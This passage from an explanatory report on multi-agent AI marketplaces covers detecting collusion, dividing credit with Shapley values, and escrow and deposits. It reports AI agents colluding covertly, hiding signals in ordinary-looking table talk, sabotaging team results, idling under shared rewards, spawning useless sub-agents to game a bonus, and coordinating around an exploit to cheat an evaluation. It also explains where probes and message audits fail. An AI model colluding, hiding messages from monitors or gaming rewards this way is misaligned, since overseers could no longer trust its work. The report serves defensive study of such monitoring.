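Agents told to favour the pair mostly colluded directly. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the results under ordinary instructions as mainly hidden collusion that appeared without prompting. But the count by itself is weak evidence, because chance alone would raise the coalition advantage in about half of the models, and 19 coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time. In one message they give as an example, an agent claims a high-priority ticket that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another one to avoid duplicates, which could easily be good teamwork. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel to talk in.

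The finding that A needs both kinds of evidence is better supported. Across the models, message scores correlated weakly and slightly negatively with the coalition advantage (−0.24 and −0.14). Someone who read only the messages would miss hidden collusion and could punish agents for plans they never carried out.

The damage colluders could do depended heavily on their role. In the hospital environment, the team's regret was normally about 0.04 to 0.09 on a normalised scale. Groups that set out to damage the team raised it to between 0.16 and 0.30 if they included the provisioner. Groups of departments alone raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models and to 0.07 with Kimi K2. In A's job, D's role most needs watching, because its approval affects everybody's work.

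Colluders also tried to persuade other agents to make choices that suited the colluders. Presenting a bad choice as helpful worked most consistently. Claiming authority or offering to return a favour sometimes backfired, because the colluders then all claimed the same task and incurred the penalty for duplicate claims.

### Auditing messages and verifying claims

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences. The first is a message audit, in which a language model reads the private channel and reports any coordination it finds there on the public channel. In 40 pairs of runs of the ticket task, with agents told to collude, the audit cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 0.71 to 6.06. The auditor was also told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even a harmless one, so it would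 have flagged two suppliers with a legitimate reason to divide their work.

The other defence is to verify claims against a reliable record. In 8 of 40 cases, the other scheduling agents accepted the colluders' false claim that somebody was away all week. When every agent could see the person's true availability, none accepted it, although the colluders sent about as many false messages. A could do the same by letting E check its document store when B claims that a file is unreadable.

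A can verify claims without reading anybody's private messages. Auditing messages, however, requires access to the channel the colluders use, and B and D can talk on a server A doesn't know about. A transcript with no sign of collusion doesn't rule it out, because agents can agree elsewhere or hide signals in ordinary-looking text.

Regret is also harder to apply to A's job than to these experiments. Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents might be colluding, most of their teams ran on a single model, and each task ended after one set of choices. A doesn't know the best possible outcome of its job, but it can approximate one for subcontracting if it requires B to keep every bid. A can then calculate what the cheapest qualified bids would have cost and ask B to explain any difference from the actual cost.

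### Looking inside the models

A monitor with access to the agents' models can examine the models' activations, the internal numbers that *TOPLOC* uses as fingerprints. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to tell one kind of behaviour from another. Rose and colleagues built the benchmark NARCBench to test whether probes can detect collusion.

Its main part, Core, has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. In each scenario, a committee of four agents votes between two options. Each scenario runs once with honest agents and once with a group of colluders who agree privately to push the worse option. The probe learns from labelled examples which pattern of activations distinguishes colluders from honest agents, and gives each agent a score. The monitor then combines the four scores into one verdict, for example by using the highest score or by comparing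 the average of the top two with the average of the others.

Two further parts test the probe on situations it wasn't trained on. Transfer has six kinds of scenario, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price, in which agents often have different roles. In Stego, one blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through innocent-sounding table talk. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 games.

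The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a random collusion run a higher score than a random honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The best way of combining scores reached 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models without any training on blackjack. A Claude Sonnet model that was given examples of the committee data and read the public conversations caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs.

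However, the best way of combining scores varied between tasks. Rose and colleagues give a statistical reason for this. If colluders rarely act but stand out when they do, the monitor should use the highest score over time. If they act constantly but barely stand out, it should add the scores up. Somebody using the monitor wouldn't know in advance which to choose, because they wouldn't yet know how the colluders behave.

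The probes also transferred only partly to other researchers' experiments in which agents had begun to collude without being told to. In one of these, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

### The J-space results

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, looked for what the activations of colluding agents have in common. They used the Jacobian lens, an existing method that translates activations in the middle of a model into words the model is disposed to produce. The J-space is the set of internal states that these words can describe.

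All the agents in NARCBench's Core ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words in their readout related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, such as "misleading" or "apologies". When the same 100 agents had honest instructions, 33 did. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the two colluders shared a concept of this kind that neither honest agent had. In 4 of 50 honest runs, some pair of agents shared one that the other agents didn't have.

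These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the word list would fit new runs, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those that were unusually common in the colluders' own readouts.

The blackjack experiment gives stronger evidence that these readouts reflect something the model uses. The researchers swapped the values for "hot" and "negative" inside the receiving player's model, at every position except the one that produces the answer. The player then decoded 57% of negative counts as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

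They also built a detector, J-PACT, which needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest. If a concept takes up fractions *z*₁ and *z*₂ of two agents' readouts, the detector scores the pair √(*z*₁*z*₂), then subtracts the average score between these two agents and the others. Suppose "conceal" takes up 9% of the readout for B and D, and 1% for two other agents. B and D score 0.09 with each other and 0.03 with each of the others, so their contrast is 0.06. The subtraction cancels out concepts that the task gives to every agent.

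The table compares J-PACT with probes trained on NARCBench's labelled data. The probe figures are averages over four models and five ways of combining scores, so they are lower than NARCBench's best results.

| Setting | AUROC of trained probes | AUROC of J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Stego | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Transfer | 0.729 | 0.519 |

On Transfer, J-PACT does about as well as guessing. Agents with different roles share concepts for reasons other than collusion, as two code reviewers would, and each agent in Transfer spoke only once. On Core, observing three rounds instead of one raised J-PACT's average from 0.78 to 0.92.

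When J-PACT raised an alarm on Core or Stego, it nearly always split the four agents correctly into two pairs, but it couldn't identify which pair was colluding, because the two honest agents also have concepts in common that the colluders lack.

### What the probes respond to

In these tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, adding agents that received the same instruction but refused.

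A probe trained using NARCBench's method couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A second published method, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code isn't public, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. They then trained a probe with refusers as examples of honest agents. It separated the two groups perfectly at first, but when they removed the instruction from the text and scored the same messages again, AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less on code reviews and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

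If B offers D a cut for approving B's records and D refuses, a monitor that responds to the offer would still flag D. A might then drop an honest checker.

Mohsin and Rahman found two further problems with how researchers evaluate collusion monitors. Some researchers score a discussion after the vote, when a simple rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99, although it detects nothing before the vote. Researchers also compare probes with monitors that read the public conversation, which may contain no evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, none of the colluders argued publicly for their option before the vote. Even a classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1% on honest discussions.

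| Monitor, scored before the vote | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes | 0% |
| Probe trained in NARCBench's way | 6% |
| Classifier that counts words | 20% |
| Best language model reading the public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |

Mohsin and Rahman trained the probe on agents' own choices. They gave all the agents the same invitation to collude and let each decide whether to join, so the probe couldn't rely on the invitation to identify colluders. It still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. However, it caught only 45% of attempts, which is too few for a dependable monitor, and adding more examples didn't help.

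Another test used a model trained to collude, with no mention of collusion in its instructions. The 86% probe almost always scored these agents higher than honest ones (AUROC above 0.99). But at the threshold set for the earlier experiments, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs.

Anybody buying a collusion monitor should therefore ask whether the seller tested it before the outcome was known, with agents that had refused to collude, and at a low false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman didn't test J-PACT, but its colluders also had instructions that the honest agents lacked, so the same question applies to its results.

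Open collusion can be easier to find with simpler tools. In one set of published examples, agents reviewing each other's work colluded openly without being told to. The 86% probe did no better than guessing on these examples, while a word-counting classifier scored 0.89.

### Access to the other company's model

Methods that use activations need access to the internals of every agent's model. A has this access only for its own agent. B, C, D and E run their agents on their own servers, or rent closed models whose developers don't reveal activations even to paying customers.

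If B uses a model that A can download, A could in principle run B's complete prompts through its own copy and compute the activations. But B would have to hand over those prompts, including its private instructions, and could remove anything incriminating first. If the prompts still contained an instruction to collude, A could find it by reading them, without computing activations.

J-PACT also requires all the agents to run the same model. A may have chosen a checker that runs a different model to avoid shared mistakes, in which case J-PACT cannot be used.

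These methods suit an organisation that runs all the agents itself, as in the large incidents so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, and Molinari and Bettineschi also cite a case where 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated around an exploit to cheat on their evaluation. A marketplace could also use probes if it hosted its sellers' models. So could a model provider that served both B and D, if its contracts with them allowed it.

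### Patterns across many jobs

Without access to the models, A has to look for collusion in what the agents do. One job rarely provides enough evidence, but a pattern can appear over many jobs.

Comparing approval rates can help detect collusion between a worker and its checker. Suppose D approves 99% of B's records and 92% of everybody else's, while other checkers approve 91% of B's. B's records aren't unusually good, and D isn't generally lenient, so the pair deserves a closer look. To detect steering, a marketplace can compare how often B hires E with how often E made the best bid.

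When agents give the same wrong answer, a rare mistake is stronger evidence of collusion than a common one. Molinari and Bettineschi point to similar methods in other fields. Researchers looking for coordinated social media accounts give less weight to posts that many people share, and there are statistical tests for detecting copying between exam candidates.

A marketplace can keep a running score for each pair of suppliers, using a sequential test that Rose and colleagues describe. Suppose honest pairs make the same unusual mistake in 1% of duplicate tasks, and colluding pairs in 10%. The score starts at 1. The marketplace multiplies it by 10 (10% divided by 1%) after each task with a shared mistake, and by 0.91 (90% divided by 99%) after each task without one. Three shared mistakes in 20 tasks bring the score to about 198, and two bring it to about 18. If the marketplace raises an alarm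 at 100, an honest pair has at most a 1% chance of setting it off, however long the monitoring continues.

That guarantee depends on the 1% match rate being right. Two honest suppliers with the same model may match far more often, so the marketplace needs a separate rate for such pairs. Fifty suppliers also form 1,225 pairs, so a 1% chance of a false alarm for each pair could mean about 12 false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm below 1% requires a threshold of 122,500, which takes six matches in 20 tasks to reach.

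A single client sees only its own jobs, but patterns of collusion may appear only across many clients. A marketplace operator can combine their records. Reid and colleagues expect failures in open environments to appear across whole populations of agents, with no central authority responsible for looking for them. Members of a colluding group know much more about the collusion than any outside observer, and the section on payments covers rewards for reporting it.

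### The cost of false alarms

Collusion is probably rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a marketplace handles 10,000 jobs and 100 of them involve collusion. The table applies the detection rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured on the committee task, including those at a stricter threshold.

| Monitor | Collusive jobs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
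|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with refusers, 1% false alarms | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| The same probe, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices, 1% false alarms | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Best language model reading the messages, 1% false alarms | 25 | 99 | 20% |

Even with the best probe set to 1%, more than half of the accused would be innocent. The stricter setting misses 16 more cases but avoids 89 false accusations.

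A threshold also has to suit the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe from one task to the other without adjusting it, the 1% false alarm rate rose to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. At 4%, the marketplace would get 396 false alarms, and if the probe still caught 86 cases, only 18% of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm is therefore a better reason to recheck a job than to fine anybody. Having an unrelated checker reread a job's 60 contracts costs $24 at the prices in A's example. Rechecking all 185 flagged jobs in the first row would cost $4,440, or about $52 for each collusive job among them, while rechecking all 10,000 jobs would cost $240,000. A would seldom have a probe, so it would need to measure the error rates of its own signals, such as approval rates, on past jobs where it knows what happened.

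## Dividing credit among contributors

Suppose the checks confirm that B's agent read the contracts, C ran the named model, and D reread its sample. A still doesn't know how much each company's work was worth. For most of the job this doesn't matter, because A agreed a separate price with each company. It matters when pay depends on the joint result, for example if A promised a bonus of up to $100 for a useful report, for B, C and D to share.

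To divide the bonus by contribution, A first estimates what the report would have earned if only some of the contributors had taken part. These figures are invented.

| Who takes part | Result | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| B | A list of clauses with some errors | $40 |
| C | Rough scores from unsorted contracts | $20 |
| D | Nothing, because D has nothing to check | $0 |
| B and C | Scores based on a list with some errors | $80 |
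| B and D | A corrected list of clauses | $50 |
| C and D | Rough scores that D can't improve | $20 |
| B, C and D | Scores based on a corrected list | $100 |

### Four ways to divide the bonus

*Equal shares* require no estimates, so nobody can dispute the calculation. Each company gets $33.33. But an idle company gets as much as the others, which is the problem of hidden effort described in the first section.

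*Pay by effort* rewards those who worked most. A can't see effort, so it would have to use a stand-in, such as what each company charges for the job ($600 for B, $96 for C and $24 for D). D would then get $3.33, although its corrections raise the bonus from $80 to $100. This rule also pays a wasteful supplier more than an efficient one.

*Removing one agent at a time* (leave-one-out) measures how much worse the result is without each one. Without B the bonus falls from $100 to $20, so B's contribution is $80. C's is $50 and D's is $20. These add up to $150 because B and C achieve much more together than apart, and the method counts that gain twice. A can scale the shares down to $100, but scaling can't fix the opposite error, where agents who duplicate each other's work get too little credit. Suppose C and F deliver identical scores. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero,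 although the report would have no scores without both of them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which three agents each supply the same perfect answer worth 14 points and the removal test credits none of them.

The *Shapley value* avoids both errors by asking what each participant adds in every order in which they could join.

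| Order of joining | B adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| B, D, C | $40 | $50 | $10 |
| C, B, D | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| C, D, B | $80 | $20 | $0 |
| D, B, C | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| D, C, B | $80 | $20 | $0 |
| Average | $58.33 | $33.33 | $8.33 |

The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result. Let *n* be the number of participants and *v*(*S*) the value of a group *S*. The share of participant *i* is the sum, over every group *S* of the other participants (including the empty one), of

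|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. When *i* is D, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. D's share is therefore 0/3 + 10/6 + 0/6 + 20/3 = $8.33.

| Rule | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $100 |
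| In proportion to charges | $83.33 | $13.33 | $3.33 | $100 |
| Removal | $80 | $50 | $20 | $150 |
| Removal, scaled down | $53.33 | $33.33 | $13.33 | $100 |
| Shapley value | $58.33 | $33.33 | $8.33 | $100 |

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 and derived it from four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Participants who add the same amount to every group get the same share. A participant who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If a result has two parts that earn separate rewards, each participant's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts. No other rule meets all four conditions. They are reasonable for dividing a known value among known participants, but they don't cover how A finds out the values or who counts as a participant.

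### A checker that finds no faults

Suppose B and C make no mistakes. B's list is then worth $50 without D, and B and C earn the full $100 by themselves. The Shapley shares are $65 for B, $35 for C and nothing for D, although D reread the same 60 contracts as before.

This gives D a reason to report faults that don't exist, and it gives B and D a reason to collude. If B leaves real errors for D to correct, the values return to those in the first table, and B and D together receive $66.67 instead of the $65 they would receive if B's work were perfect. C pays the $1.67 difference, and the finished report is the same in both cases.

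D's share also depends on what "without D" means. If A deletes D's report from the finished job, nothing else changes, so D gets no credit. But B may have worked carefully only because it knew that D would check. If A reran the whole job with B knowing that nobody would check, B might skip some contracts, which would show that D's presence was valuable. Methods based only on the finished work miss this deterrent effect.

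A does better to pay D a fee than a share of the bonus, and it can measure D's care with the deliberately altered records described earlier. With D's corrections available to everyone, B and C split the bonus $65 to $35. This split is the same whether or not B made errors that D had to correct, so A needs another way to charge B for those errors.

### The cost of finding the group values

Three participants can form eight groups, including the empty one. Ten can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty can form 1,048,576. In A's job, running each smaller group to find the missing values would mean repeating each company's work three times. At the agreed prices, that would cost 3 × $720 = $2,160 to divide a bonus of $100. A could save most of this by reusing B's list, which doesn't depend on the others, but C would have to score the contracts again without it.

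The reruns may not give stable values either. An agent can write something different each time, which changes the text that later agents respond to. The scoring also varies. Jiang and colleagues had a language model judge 206 items from scoring guides three times each, with the agents' answers fixed and the randomness setting at zero. The judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 5.3% of the items when scoring the whole team's work, and on 22.3% it did so for at least one of the smaller groups. Small errors matter most to participants with small shares. If A values the work of B and C at $85 when the right figure is $80, D's share drops by a fifth, from $8.33 to $6.67.

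When the participants are separate companies, they can also influence the reruns. Suppose B tries harder in the run where it works alone and raises that run's value from $40 to $60. B's share of the real bonus goes up by $6.67, although the real report is no better.

Sampling is the usual way to reduce the number of runs. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) mentions two ways to do this. The simpler is to draw random orders and average what each participant adds. For twenty participants, 100 orders require at most about 1,900 group values. If a participant's contribution varies between orders as much as D's does, its estimated share will usually be within $1.80 of the exact share. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

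*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the two Yang-led teams in earlier sections) proposes shortening each run instead. To estimate the result without one agent, the method replays the original record up to that agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, and a fixed default output, such as a blank, replaces the missing agent's messages. An agent that made the result worse gets a negative share. To divide each agent's share among its messages, a judge labels each message as helping, opposing or not affecting the agent's overall contribution. If the job failed, the method looks for the first error and gives credit for attempts to repair it.

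The proposal is purely theoretical, and Yang and colleagues leave testing to future work. Their claim that copying another agent's work earns almost nothing is only partly true. An agent that can only copy, and so contributes nothing when the original author is absent, does get zero. But if C and F could each produce the scores alone, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, even though A needed only one of them.

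### Working out credit from a single run

Jiang and colleagues' method avoids reruns by examining the conversation that took place. It assumes that A has a scoring guide with points for each item.

1. A language model finds the statements in the final output that earned points.
2. It traces each statement back to the earlier statements on which it depends, and notes which agent took each step.
3. From this it works out which sets of agents were enough to produce each item, and drops any agent that a set doesn't need.
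4. It applies the Shapley formula to those sets.

In one example, four agents treat a patient with chest pain. The first lists the signs and symptoms. The second infers a heart attack from them and recommends a reduced dose because the patient weighs only 50 kilograms. The third diagnoses the heart attack directly from the medical record, and the fourth writes the prescription.

The diagnosis is worth 10 points. Either the first two agents together or the third alone could supply it, so the third gets 6.67 points and the first two get 1.67 each. The prescription is worth 20 points and needs the first, second and fourth agents, so each of them gets 6.67. The third agent gets nothing for the prescription, because the reduced dose requires the first two agents anyway, and they can also supply the diagnosis.

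Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents, and compared its results with exact Shapley values.

| Method | Model calls per question | Rank correlation with exact shares | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 95.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Removal | 54.8 | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| One overall judgement by a language model | 13.7 | 0.479 | 12.90 |
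| Single-run method | 13.7 | 0.814 | 6.61 |

The single-run method was clearly the best of those that needed fewer calls than the exact calculation, and it needed 85.7% fewer. However, the researchers chose conditions that suited it. The three agents worked on separate parts of each question without influencing each other, and the comparison left out items on which the judge's verdicts were contradictory. With four agents, the rank correlation dropped to 0.665.

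Some of the errors would be hard to defend to a supplier. In one case, a guide allotted seven points for recognising that a patient's ulcers might indicate a tropical disease. One agent wrote that the ulcers should raise strong suspicion of the disease, and another named it as the diagnosis. The two should have shared the points, but the method gave all seven to the first agent because the guide specified a possibility and the second agent had stated a certainty.

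A second experiment used 200 cases from four more realistic workflows, including meeting summaries and calculations from tables. No correct division of credit exists for these cases, so Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into each agent's work and measured how far the team's score fell. Agents with more credit generally did more damage when corrupted, with an average rank correlation of 0.868 for medium and strong corruption and 0.612 for weak corruption. But an agent could contribute very little and still ruin the result if its position gave it control over later steps, so credit is a poor guide to which agents A needs to watch.

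They also replaced the model that traces the statements with four others. The agents' ranking stayed similar, with correlations between 0.816 and 0.959, but the sizes of their shares varied more, and the researchers claim only that the ranking is stable. A ranking is enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve. But A has to pay specific amounts, and B would have reason to object if a change of tracing model moved $10 from B to C.

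The method also needs the text that passed between the agents, so A would again have to rely on B's own records. Even if the records are accurate, an agent that knows how the method works could insert plausible statements early in the conversation so that later results appear to depend on them.

### Idle agents under a shared reward

Developers who train language models to work in teams often give every member the same reward, so these experiments offer some evidence of how equal shares affect effort.

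*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, an existing training method that uses two copies of one model. A planning agent breaks a mathematics problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The reward depends only on the final answer, and both agents receive it for every turn they took.

The reasoning agent often became what Zhang and colleagues call a "lazy agent". It left its turns blank, or summarised and copied what the planner had written. The planner did almost all the work.

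To measure this, the researchers looked at how much each message affected the next one. They blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and compared its next-word probabilities with and without that message. If the probabilities barely changed, the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero.

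The idleness came with a small loss of performance. On 500 mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. A single agent trained alone averaged 55.1% over seven tests, and the ReMA pair averaged 52.0%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the way the training formula divides the learning signal by the number of turns. Each turn has a weight of one half in a two-turn conversation and one quarter in a four-turn conversation. When both conversations end in the right answer, the model learns more from the short one, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training. They say the formula also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but a larger weight also makes the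 penalty larger, so the formula should discourage short conversations in that case.

Their other evidence for the explanation is better. They removed the division by turns, rewarded messages for their influence, and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help. The average score rose to 58.4%. On one set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% when the researchers put the division by turns back and 45.3% without the reward for influence.

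The shared reward was only part of the cause, and a different formula might reduce idleness with the same reward. The agents were also copies of one model in training, with no separate owners or costs to save. The experiments show that a team can look productive while one member does nothing, but not how often B would stop working if A paid equal shares.

Influence is also a poor basis for pay. A false statement that misleads everybody has a lot of influence, while D's confirmation that a record is correct may have almost none. Measuring influence requires the same access to B's model as the collusion probes in the last section.

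Rewarding activity can encourage agents to add work that contributes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, describes how a coordinating agent can exploit a bonus for working in parallel by starting sub-agents that have nothing useful to do. The developers of Kimi's Agent Swarm, which can run 100 sub-agents or more, added a term to the training reward to counter this.

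Such a bonus doesn't always cause trouble. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes a model trained to split its reasoning into parallel branches, with a bonus for speed, and reports no clear sign of redundant branches. The bonus was small and capped, and each attempt had a limit of 40,000 tokens, so a correct answer was always worth more than extra branches.

### Claiming more credit by splitting an identity

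An owner can also add agents to collect more shares. Suppose B and C can produce a $100 result together but nothing of value alone. The Shapley value gives them $50 each. B then registers two agents and splits its work equally between them. The result still needs every part, so each of the three participants now gets $33.33, and B collects $66.67 for the same work.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) shows that if *n* participants are all indispensable and one of them splits into *k* identities, its total share rises from 1/*n* to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). If B used ten identities against C alone, B would take 10/11 of the money. The paper uses the two-party case to prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley shares to the reported participants and remove the incentive to split.

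*Coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) showed that where participants can join anonymously, they can use false names to manipulate the Shapley value and several other standard rules for dividing credit.

Splitting can also reduce a participant's credit. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) considers two participants with five votes each. Winning takes six votes, so each gets half the credit. If one splits into five identities with one vote each, the other needs only one of them to win. The unsplit participant's share rises to 5/6, and the five identities share the remaining 1/6. B therefore gains from splitting if C needs every new identity, and loses if any one of them would be enough.

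For the same reason, a participant may gain by withholding part of its contribution. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) gives an example in which one adviser has one argument and a second adviser has two. The first adviser's argument persuades the client when combined with either of the other two. If the Shapley formula credits each argument separately, the second adviser gets a third of the reward. If the second adviser hides one of its arguments, its remaining argument becomes indispensable and earns half.

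Researchers have proposed several remedies, each with a drawback.

The *Banzhaf value* averages what a participant adds to each possible group of the others, giving every group the same weight. When B splits in two in the $100 example, B's two identities and C get $25 each. B gains nothing, because its total is still $50, but C loses half of its original $50. The remaining $25 is unassigned. If A keeps it, A profits whenever a supplier uses false names.

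*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) modifies the Shapley value for open environments. The 2009 paper on recommendations applies this version to each argument, regardless of who presents it, and reports that agents no longer gain by hiding an argument. To use this method, A would need to know the value of every combination of pieces of work, which is even more information than the value of every group of companies.

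A rule that resists every manipulation by a group may have to ignore contributions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) considers groups that shift value among their own members, as B and D did when B left errors for D to find. It proves that with three or more participants, equal division is the only rule that pays out the full amount, treats identical participants alike and fully resists such shifts. But equal division is easy to exploit with false names. If three companies share equally and B registers twice, B's share rises from a third to a half.

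The practical remedy is to count companies instead of agents, using the identity checks described earlier. But B can still get the same advantage from a genuine subcontractor. If B passes an indispensable part of its work to E, and A counts E as a separate contributor, B and E together get two thirds of the bonus, whereas B alone would have got half. A should therefore divide the bonus only among the companies it hired, and let B pay E out of B's share.

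### Proving that the sum is correct

B, C and D may not trust A to calculate the shares. *DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves the calculation is correct and then pays through a program on a blockchain.

Every possible group of agents first carries out the task. The system publishes hashes of the outputs and of the value assigned to each group. A coordinator then calculates the Shapley shares and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals neither the outputs nor the values of the smaller groups. The proof shows that the outputs and values match the published hashes, that the shares follow from the Shapley formula, and that they add up to the total. If the proof is valid, the program pays the agents.

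Xia and colleagues tested the system with teams that traded cryptocurrency on historical prices. Producing the proof took about four minutes with four agents and about twelve with ten. Checking it took less than half a second in both cases. The proof does not reduce the work of finding the group values, and a team of ten has 1,024 groups.

The proof also doesn't cover the step in which somebody decides what each group's output is worth. Suppose somebody records $60 for B working alone when the right figure is $40. The hash matches the false figure, the formula gives $65 to B, $30 to C and $5 to D, and the shares add up to $100. The proof is valid, but B receives $6.67 too much.

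Xia and colleagues argue that honesty is each agent's best policy under their system. Their argument covers an agent that changes its output after the hash is published or interferes with the calculation. It doesn't cover false values, or B registering twice, which would give B a larger share even when the formula is calculated correctly.

If the group values are not confidential, A doesn't need such a proof. It can publish the seven figures from the first table, and B, C and D can each quickly repeat the calculation. They are more likely to disagree about whether B's list was worth $40 on its own. To settle that, the companies can agree on a scoring guide before the work starts and have an outsider with no share in the bonus rescore a random sample of the groups.

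## Payments, deposits and disputes

If A pays before delivery, B can take the money and deliver nothing, but if A pays afterwards, A can keep the records and refuse to pay. *Escrow* protects both companies, because a third party or a program holds A's money and releases it to B only once the work passes its checks.

### Holding the payment until the checks pass

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, specify an identity system for agents that includes escrow. In outline, a job would go like this.

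1. When B registers its agent, it chooses from a public library the tests that the agent's work must pass. The agent then completes a sample task in protected hardware.
2. A puts its payment into a program on a blockchain.
3. Each model or tool call by B's agent produces a signed receipt. If the agent contacts an outside service, a notary service can confirm the address and record a hash of the data.
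4. The system draws verifiers at random from parties that have put up money, and they compare the receipts with the chosen tests.
5. If enough verifiers agree that the work passed, they sign a joint receipt and the program pays B.

The payment's states include "open", "pending", "completed", "refunded" and "disputed". The "completed" state depends on the verifiers, whereas in A2A the worker reports its own task as completed.

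All of this has been specified but not tested. Goenka and colleagues leave measurements of speed and cost to future work, along with attacks such as corrupting the verifiers. Their design requires verifiers to put up money and keeps records for disputes, but they don't say how much money or who decides the disputes. *TessPay* (2026), the payment design behind their proposal, analyses possible attacks by reasoning through them, without carrying them out.

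Receipts could show that B's agent fetched contract 417 and sent it to a model, but not that it found every liability cap, so D's rereading would have to be one of the tests. The escrow in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* pays without anyone's approval when the agent formally proves that it has reached the goal, and refunds the client if the deadline comes first. It suits a hotel booking better than a search for clauses.

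Some agents already get paid through escrow. Xiong and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which one escrow program holds the money for every job and later pays the agent after deducting fees for the platform and the evaluator. A flaw in that program could put every client's money at risk. A should make sure its evaluator earns the same fee whatever the verdict, or the evaluator will have a reason to approve bad work.

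### How large a deposit has to be

Escrow alone may not stop B from cheating, because at worst B earns nothing. Suppose A pays $120 for a smaller job of 240 contracts. Honest work costs B $80 and leaves a profit of $40. If B skips the work and A has a 20% chance of finding out, B makes $96 on average.

A can ask B for a deposit that B loses if A catches it cheating. Let *W* be the pay, *c* the cost of honest work, *q* the chance that A catches a cheat, and *S* the deposit. Honest work earns *W* − *c*. Cheating earns *W* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *S* with probability *q*, which averages (1 − *q*)*W* − *qS*. Honesty pays better when

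*q*(*W* + *S*) > *c*.

The chance that B is caught, multiplied by everything B would then lose, must exceed the cost B saves by cheating. In the example, 0.2 × (120 + *S*) must exceed 80, so the deposit *S* must exceed $280.

| Chance that A catches a cheat | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $680 |
| 20% | $280 |
| 40% | $80 |
| Over 67% | No deposit needed |

More checking therefore reduces the deposit. The 20% figure fits a client that checks only one job in five. If D rereads a few contracts from every job, B has almost no chance of getting away with skipping them all. Skipping a few doesn't pay either. B saves $1.60 by skipping 2% of the contracts, but five random checks catch this about 10% of the time, so B loses about $11.50 per job on average in forfeited fees. This assumes that A keeps the whole fee if even one contract was skipped, which is too harsh if A can't tell skipping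 from an honest mistake.

The formula also leaves out B's reputation. A supplier that expects to lose future clients if A exposes it needs a smaller deposit.

### Bribing the checker

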